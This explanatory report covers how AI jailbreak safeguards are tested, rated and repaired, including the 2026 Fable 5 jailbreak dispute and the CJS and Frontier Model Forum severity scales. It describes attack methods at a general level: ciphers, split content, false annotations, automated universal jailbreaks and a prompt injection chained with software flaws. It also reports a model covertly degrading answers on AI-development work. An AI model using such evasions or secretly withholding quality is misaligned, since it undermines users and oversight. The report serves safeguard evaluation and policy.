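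MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, uses a fixed test to measure how much jailbreaks reduce a model's safety. The test first scores the model's answers to plain harmful requests, then applies a standard set of jailbreaks and scores the answers with the same judge. The difference between the two scores is called the "resilience gap". In a preliminary version described in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score under attack fell by 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and by 25.27 points for five models that also accept images.

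The resilience gap helps separate weakness under attack from a general willingness to answer harmful requests. But it can be misleading without the underlying scores, because a model that answered every harmful request would have no gap. A model whose score falls from 95% to 80% under attack has a gap of 15 points, while one whose score falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of only 10 points but gives far more harmful answers.

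### Hours, money and detail

Some testers report how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak. A developer can compare that time with how long an attacker might be willing to spend, which is hard to do with a percentage.

For Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, the headline figure could be either the 1,736 hours of red-teaming or the 30 hours before the one high-risk discovery. If testers find no jailbreak, the hours they spent are only a minimum for how long those testers would need. A novice might need ten times as long as an expert, or never succeed. The hours also measure the time spent finding a jailbreak, and someone who copies one from a forum may need only a few minutes.

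An estimate of the money needed to break a safeguard can include computing, accounts and hired expertise as well as time. It is probably the best measure for comparing human and automated attackers, but it soon goes out of date because computing prices and the skill of the models used in attacks keep changing.

In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI asks developers to report how easily people can bypass their safeguards, along with false positives. It also asks how well the model performs after a bypass, because the quality of the answers matters too. GovAI wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the safeguards may differ.

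### The UK institute's five steps

None of these measures determines whether a model is safe enough to release. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a process for making that decision in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. For example, "Safeguards must prevent a person with basic programming skills from getting help with a cyberattack" is a requirement that testers can examine, unlike a rule for customers such as "Users may not plan cyberattacks."

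The developer then lists its safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful help, some keep dangerous users out, and others, such as a bounty programme, maintain the protection over time. Third, it collects evidence from red-teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, and has outsiders gather some of it or review it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments, since a new jailbreak can make earlier results obsolete. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan together meet the original requirements, ideally in a document that outsiders can criticise.

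The order of the steps makes it harder for a developer to choose a standard after seeing the results. But the process does not set the standard, so a developer could follow every step and still choose a weak one.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might connect red-teaming results to a limit on risk. Researchers from AISI, Redwood Research and other organisations wrote it for an imaginary company. It considers novice attackers who have less than $30,000 and each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

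The developer estimates the risk as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what these novices would ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour, with partial credit for less helpful answers.
3. When a red-teamer does something that would normally lead to a ban, the developer lets them continue but adds the time a real attacker would need to get another account. A separate team measures that time.
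4. The developer combines the results into a curve showing how much time it takes to evade the safeguards for any number of requests.
5. An "uplift model" uses this curve to estimate how much harm the assistant would add.

The annual risk in the uplift model is:

$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers take longer to reach the same chance of success:

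$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

*Q* is the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get *r* requests past them. If 30 requests would take 15 days without safeguards and evading the safeguards adds 45 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success they would otherwise have had after 15.

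The following example uses invented numbers. Ten people make an attempt each year, of whom five give up after 60 days and five after 200. Safeguards make everything take four times as long.

| | Success within 60 days | Success within 200 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.085 |

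The assistant adds 0.57 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.055 with them. The developer multiplies the second figure by the damage from each success and compares the result with the limit it set beforehand.

The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
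- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards.
- Attackers aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but say a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, which is harder for some assumptions than for others. If getting each answer takes days, a sensible attacker will ask only the most useful questions and find the other answers elsewhere. The safeguards would then delay the attacker less than the model predicts. Attempts are also not independent if attackers share a jailbreak.

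Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all the protection. With their example settings, the annual risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore stay below the limit. They assumed that news of the jailbreak would not attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

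The complete safety case must also show that the red-teamers are at least as capable as the novices, that the tested safeguards match those in the product, and that the company will keep them in place. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, and they leave open how to handle harms that an attacker could cause within days. The model is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. No one can judge whether 100 hours of resistance is enough without a threshold. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a developer that has set one can make release decisions that others can follow.

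### Vassilev's proof

The safety case aims for low risk, not perfect protection. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that perfect protection is impossible. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents the argument, which builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

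Vassilev treats guardrails, his term for safeguards of every kind, as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding a harmless remark about the weather. He shows that, for any checker, some true statement about the forbidden prompts has no proof that the checker can verify. He concludes that any finite set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through. A second theorem extends the argument to real models, which limit the length of a prompt.

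The conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. In the appendix, the statement the checker can't prove is about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, while a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the text. If the checker could prove that some prompt needs a very long program, a short program could search through all the proofs, find that prompt and print it, which would be a contradiction.

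This is a real limit on what a set of rules can prove, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. The proof also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts, because its search goes through them one by one. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, though it would be useless.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a more carefully limited result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. No algorithm can do this for a policy against all programs that would ever take a certain harmful action, because a program might run for any length of time before taking it. Every filter for that policy will make infinitely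 many mistakes.

Even this result has limited bearing on a particular product. Real models produce answers of limited length, so a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an extremely long list. A filter can also make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny average error rate, if it makes them on texts that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues stress that their result does not show how likely an attack is to succeed or how much it would cost.

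Vassilev's proof also doesn't establish how hard an attack would be, as he points out, because it gives no method for finding a prompt that works. Earlier work by Ball and colleagues, which Amer and colleagues summarise, comes closer to addressing difficulty by showing that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, a perfect filter may exist but take too much computation to use. Skilled people keep breaking current systems, which is a better reason than these theoretical results to doubt that any of them is unbreakable.

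### Raising the cost and repairing quickly

According to NIST, Vassilev proposes making new jailbreaks require more resources than attackers have. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Ordinary computer security works in much the same way, since an imperfect defense may still deter an attacker.

Automation makes this harder. Feng and colleagues point out that attackers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If 0.05% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 2,000 attempts on average. Those would take a person 100 hours at three minutes each, but running them with a program would cost $20 at one cent each.

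Account enforcement can restore much of the cost. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, the program needs 100 accounts. At $50 each, the total rises from $20 to about $5,000. Enforcement works only if the developer notices the attempts, and an attacker can avoid some of the cost by practising on an open-weight model first. Enforcement is also much less useful against prompt injection, where the attacker may not need an account.

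Fast repairs help less when attackers can quickly find a new jailbreak. If each search takes 60 days and each repair takes 14, an attacker has a working jailbreak about 19% of the time. If automation reduces the search to one day, the attacker has one about 93% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure in the way that good encryption is if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours.

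Developers' automated attacks may find many weaknesses first, but an outside attacker needs only one that the developers haven't found and fixed. Making attacks difficult and fixing weaknesses quickly are therefore most convincing as defences against slow projects, such as making a biological weapon, because losing access after a few weeks could ruin the attempt. They are less convincing against a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

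With agents, developers can avoid part of this race. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. A company that blocks all payments by its email assistant does not have to recognise every message that might trick the assistant into making one. But the company must list the dangerous actions correctly, and the assistant can no longer pay legitimate bills.

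## What happens when a jailbreak is found after release?

A developer that learns of a jailbreak in a released model has to judge how dangerous the jailbreak is, build a fix that doesn't block too much legitimate work, and decide whether people can keep using the model in the meantime. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

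### From release to suspension in three days

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safeguards were therefore the main thing preventing Fable 5's users from using those abilities.

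Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Officials also received reports of jailbreaks by several other companies, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

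On Friday 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

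### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic reports that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. From this, Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

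David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X. According to Fortune (2026), he claimed that a "highly credible" partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. But Anthropic said on the day of the order that the authorities had not identified specific concerns. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials might have told Anthropic about a jailbreak without explaining why it worried them. According to CNAS, Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence".

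The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also feared an organisation connected with China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation or how. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied the order was related to Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government and said the issue could be easily resolved. If the fear about China influenced the decision, showing that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

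Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk, while Techzine reported that she denied any jailbreak had occurred. The disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Fable 5 did something its safeguards were supposed to block, but Moussouris thinks a model ought to do it.

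Techzine also reported that more than a hundred security experts wanted the government to rescind the order. Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had read the underlying report, so the others' opposition to the order is better evidence that defenders valued the model than that the bypass was harmless.

Anthropic's comparison is the best evidence that the bypass was minor. It shows that other models could handle the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but not how Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same technique on much harder targets. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique abilities, and that CAISI's researchers, after testing the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But that last claim is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without Amazon's report.

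The order also worried other developers. One person told Axios the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because the government had shown it could take a model off the market immediately. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, OpenAI then chose a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models, apparently in response.

### The safety margin

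Anthropic calls the bypass borderline because it had set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless and pass only those that look very clearly safe. The blocked but probably harmless requests make up what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous), and a certain disguise lowers any score by 25 points. A request for a complete cyberattack scores 90 openly and 65 in disguise. A classifier that blocks everything above 70 lets the disguised request through. One that blocks everything above 40 stops it, but also blocks a routine request to scan a public network, which scores 50. With the disguise, the scan request scores 25 and gets through. This is technically a jailbreak, but the attacker gains only a routine scan. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks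 of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category, which it distinguishes from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones.

After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that its classifiers are meant to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
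| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. For example, security teams regularly test whether they can avoid detection or move data out of a network. Anthropic prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders and appear often in real attacks.

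Anthropic allows Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, because defenders need to find and fix them. It wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find. This line is hard to enforce because nobody knows how difficult a vulnerability is to find until someone has looked for it. The line also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

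### What legitimate users lost

Users noticed mistaken blocks from the first day. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The classifier that Anthropic later added in response to Amazon's report made these blocks more common, but the company gave no figure for the increase when it announced the change.

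When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes this happening after a request to find recent research on jailbreaks. Switching models is less disruptive than a refusal, and Opus 4.8 is good enough for much routine work. In Anthropic's own tests, it could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. The switch is much less useful to a defender who needs to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, which may be the ones a well-equipped attacker is looking for.

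Anthropic handled requests about frontier AI development differently. When Fable 5's safeguards detected such work, such as building the systems used to train large models, they made the model's answers worse without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

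Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected that the policy underhandedly took away his access to the best models for his work. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

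The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn what triggers it, because they can't tell when a classifier has intervened. But innocent users can't tell either, and might spend days on a flawed design without suspecting that the model had withheld its best answer. They also can't report the mistake, so the company loses one of its best sources of information about false positives. The visible notices for cybersecurity and biology avoid these problems, and Anthropic evidently considered those safeguards strong enough without secrecy.

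### Trusted access

Many of these drawbacks arise because a classifier can't distinguish an authorised test of a bank's defences from a real attack on the bank. In a trusted-access scheme, the developer checks the person or organisation first and then relaxes the safeguards. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, which vetted partners can use for defensive work that Fable 5 would block. Anthropic describes Fable 5's block on high-risk dual-use requests as temporary, lasting until the company can reliably limit such work to legitimate users.

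Better identity checks might also have made the June suspension less drastic. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept both models running for Americans, though users elsewhere and its own foreign staff would still have lost access.

Vetting favours people who can prove they belong to a recognised organisation. A large bank's security team can do this more easily than an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software, even if all three need the same help. The first approved organisations were also American, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

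The version for trusted users is also a more valuable target because it has fewer safeguards. An attacker who steals an approved account, or an employee who misuses one, may not need a jailbreak. The reported fear about Chinese access concerned Mythos, the model meant only for trusted partners. The report is unconfirmed, but it illustrates why a developer that offers such a version still has to monitor approved accounts and secure the model.

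### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It is similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

CJS has four axes. Two concern what the attacker gains:

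- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is 4, for work at the level of an expert or a large saving of an expert's time, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the model produces many false leads that only an expert could sort out.
- **Breadth** measures how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

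The others concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm:

- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little effort and skill someone who already has the technique would need to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

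The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (CJS-4) and an attack copied from common tutorials (CJS-0), according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

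Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from arguing down an inconvenient result. It offers less protection against unduly low scores on the individual axes, which also depend on judgement.

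A score of 0 for capability gain ends the calculation at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and uses it to find the flaw before anyone else knows of it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak gets a serious rating. Even if the technique worked on nothing else and scored 0 for breadth, reviewers could raise the level because the software was used almost everywhere.

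Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so the attacker's capability gain is 0, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. The calculation stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 no matter how easy or well known the technique is.

Measuring against existing tools keeps engineers from rushing to block help that anyone can get elsewhere. It also makes a jailbreak's rating depend partly on what other companies release. If another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak could fall from a high level to CJS-0 even though attackers have become more dangerous. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a fall in ratings would not show that AI models had become safer.

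The rule also favours Anthropic's position in June. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did for Amazon, the capability gain was 0 and the bypass would rate CJS-0. It is sensible to measure the extra harm that an attacker could do, but Anthropic wrote the rule just after a dispute in which it had used the same argument. That is a good reason for others to check the rule.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

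In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The Forum kept the four questions and changed most of the names:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain over existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
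| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone use it in an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can someone find it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if the model can then carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. It gets 3 for ease of deployment if a novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack, and 0 if an expert has to guide the model throughout. It gets 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised computing infrastructure.

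The Forum groups the factors into severity and likelihood and adds the results. It also gives capability gain more influence by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a small capability gain could still get many points for being broad, easy to use and well known. The Forum's ceiling should prevent this.

Both systems measure capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time. For example, attackers can already pay criminals to flood a website with traffic until it fails, so a jailbroken model that offers the same service scores 0 for capability gain. It could score higher if it made the attack more effective than those already for sale. A score of 0 means that the company should deal with the jailbreak through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings, and the Forum stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful.

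The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then. The most detailed criticism so far was written before this version, about Anthropic's draft, but much of it still applies.

Resilient Cyber argues that a severity score leaves out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. None of the Forum's four factors covers this. Kumari reports that Microsoft, a founding member of the Forum, advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

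The history of CVSS suggests that the omission could matter. For years, US government agencies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing software, even though the scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The government has since replaced those deadlines with a method that takes such factors into account. A company that used jailbreak ratings the same way might fix a jailbreak with a high severity rating that nobody uses before a lower-rated one that is causing harm.

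Resilient Cyber also objects to companies controlling the scale used to rate their own models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success. The Forum's version only partly answers the objection, because it moves control from one company to an association founded by four of them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even after FAR.AI reports a finding, developers alone decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

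CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variations on models from several companies, and decide how severe they are. Its four axes overlap with the others but add "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth is useful for assessing cyberattacks, which usually take many steps.

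CNAS also lists responses in increasing order of strength: fixing the single jailbreak, correcting the whole safeguard system, requiring verified identities, and ending public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their own security. Such a process might not have prevented the suspension in June, but officials would have tested the bypass on other models before deciding. Anthropic would then not have been the main source of evidence on whether its own model was dangerous.

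### Rapid response

A severity rating helps a developer decide how urgently to act on a jailbreak, but the developer still has to fix it. One method is rapid response, in which the developer uses a few examples of a new jailbreak to train a defence against the whole class of similar attacks.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael, Sleight and colleagues gave a language model an example of a jailbreak and had it write many similar ones, a step they called proliferation. They then used the new examples to adapt a defence and measured how well it resisted further attacks. Alwin Peng later became one of the original members of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team.

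Researchers compared five methods of responding to newly found jailbreaks. The best was to fine-tune a classifier that checks the user's input. With just one example of each type of jailbreak, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 on a separate set that differed more from the examples. These reductions would bring a 24% success rate to below 0.1% and below 1.6%, respectively.

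The difference between the two results matters because attackers change their methods once a defence blocks them. The outcome also depended on which model wrote the extra examples and how many it wrote. A weak model might only change a few words each time.

The new Fable 5 classifier is a real example of the same general approach, though Anthropic has not described how it produced the training examples. The company had a tested fix 18 days after the government's order, working under extra pressure because public access was suspended. Its figure of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. These results are closer to the 2024 experiment's test on similar attacks than to its harder test, and they don't show how well the classifier stops a determined attacker who varies the technique.

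A fast response also depends on someone reading the report. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch around the clock its main channels for jailbreak reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using against power grids or banks, it promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing.

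Engineers who have a week to stop a dangerous jailbreak may reasonably choose a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests and refine it later. But if they respond to 20 jailbreaks in a year and each fix blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, together the fixes could block up to 1%. Developers therefore need to retest old fixes against harmless traffic as well as the original attack, and narrow or remove those that no longer give enough protection to justify the harmless requests they block.

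## What have outside testers found?

Developers learn of some jailbreaks from government testers, who can often attack a model before its release. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Non-profits, private firms and occasionally rival developers also run tests. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its results are most useful for showing how long each system took to break, on which subjects, and whether the developer's fixes worked.

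### What government testers can see

AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI has no regulatory power, so it depends on developers for access. OpenAI and Anthropic work with both institutes under voluntary agreements. AISI expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

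On 12 September 2025, the two companies described what they had shared with the testers, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers got much more than an ordinary user does:

| What the testers got | How it helps them |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of new safeguards | They can report a weakness before the safeguard goes into use |
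| Models with few or no safeguards | They can check whether a jailbreak gets answers as good as an unguarded model's |
| The detailed rules on forbidden content | They can concentrate on what the developer most wants to block |
| Classifier scores (Anthropic) or the monitor's chain of thought (OpenAI) | They can see why an attack failed and how close it came |
| Some safeguards and account bans switched off (OpenAI) | They can test one layer at a time and continue after the system has flagged them |

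Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.8. A tester who can see the scores gets 0.97 on the first attempt and 0.83 on the next. The tester knows the change helped and will probably try more of the same. An attacker who can't see the scores gets two identical refusals and may abandon a promising method.

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. These rounds continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of its system to help the testers follow up on earlier results. Anthropic had daily contact with its government testers during critical phases. Both companies concluded that testers find more in a long collaboration than in a single test before release, because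 they come to know the system.

### What developers changed in 2025

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during those months. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained parts of its classifiers. OpenAI also built test cases from the universal jailbreaks AISI had found against its monitoring and used them to measure later improvements.

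Some of the weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product. In some places, harmful text could enter or leave without passing through moderation, so a better classifier would not have helped. Testers who attack only the model or only the classifier would miss this kind of flaw, which is a good reason to test the complete product as well.

According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI expects it would notice and ban a real attacker who triggered that many. That seems likely for someone working from one account, but the testers worked with bans switched off, so they did not measure how well bans would have stopped them.

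Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic reports that false annotations in the text could make an early version miss harmful content entirely. Other attacks used ciphers or broke forbidden material into innocent-looking pieces. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

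The universal jailbreak with the largest effect encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. It did not describe the new design in its September account, but the result may be the exchange classifier it published four months later, which reads a question and its answer together and deals with disguises of this kind.

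CAISI's best-documented finding was an attack on ChatGPT agent. It combined a prompt injection with two ordinary software flaws that had at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, much faster than a company can usually retrain a model or classifier.

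Nearly all these details come from the companies. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tools and information about the safeguards, and NIST confirmed CAISI's part, but both referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The posts are believable because the companies admit to serious weaknesses in them. However, the companies do not say there how many of the reported weaknesses remained unfixed, or how long most of the repairs took.

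### From ten minutes to seven hours

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Using a publicly known attack, an expert needed ten minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

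The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure comes from two systems and one subject, though the wording suggests a general trend. AISI did not name the systems or say whether the same company made both. The two times also measure somewhat different things, since applying a known attack is quicker than inventing one. If the developer of the earlier system had blocked that one public attack, breaking the system could have taken hours instead of ten minutes, without any deeper improvement.

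The comparison may also understate the progress. Davies, whose team did the testing, says his testers develop more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improve. A safeguard that takes them seven hours to break now is probably stronger than one that would have taken them seven hours half a year earlier.

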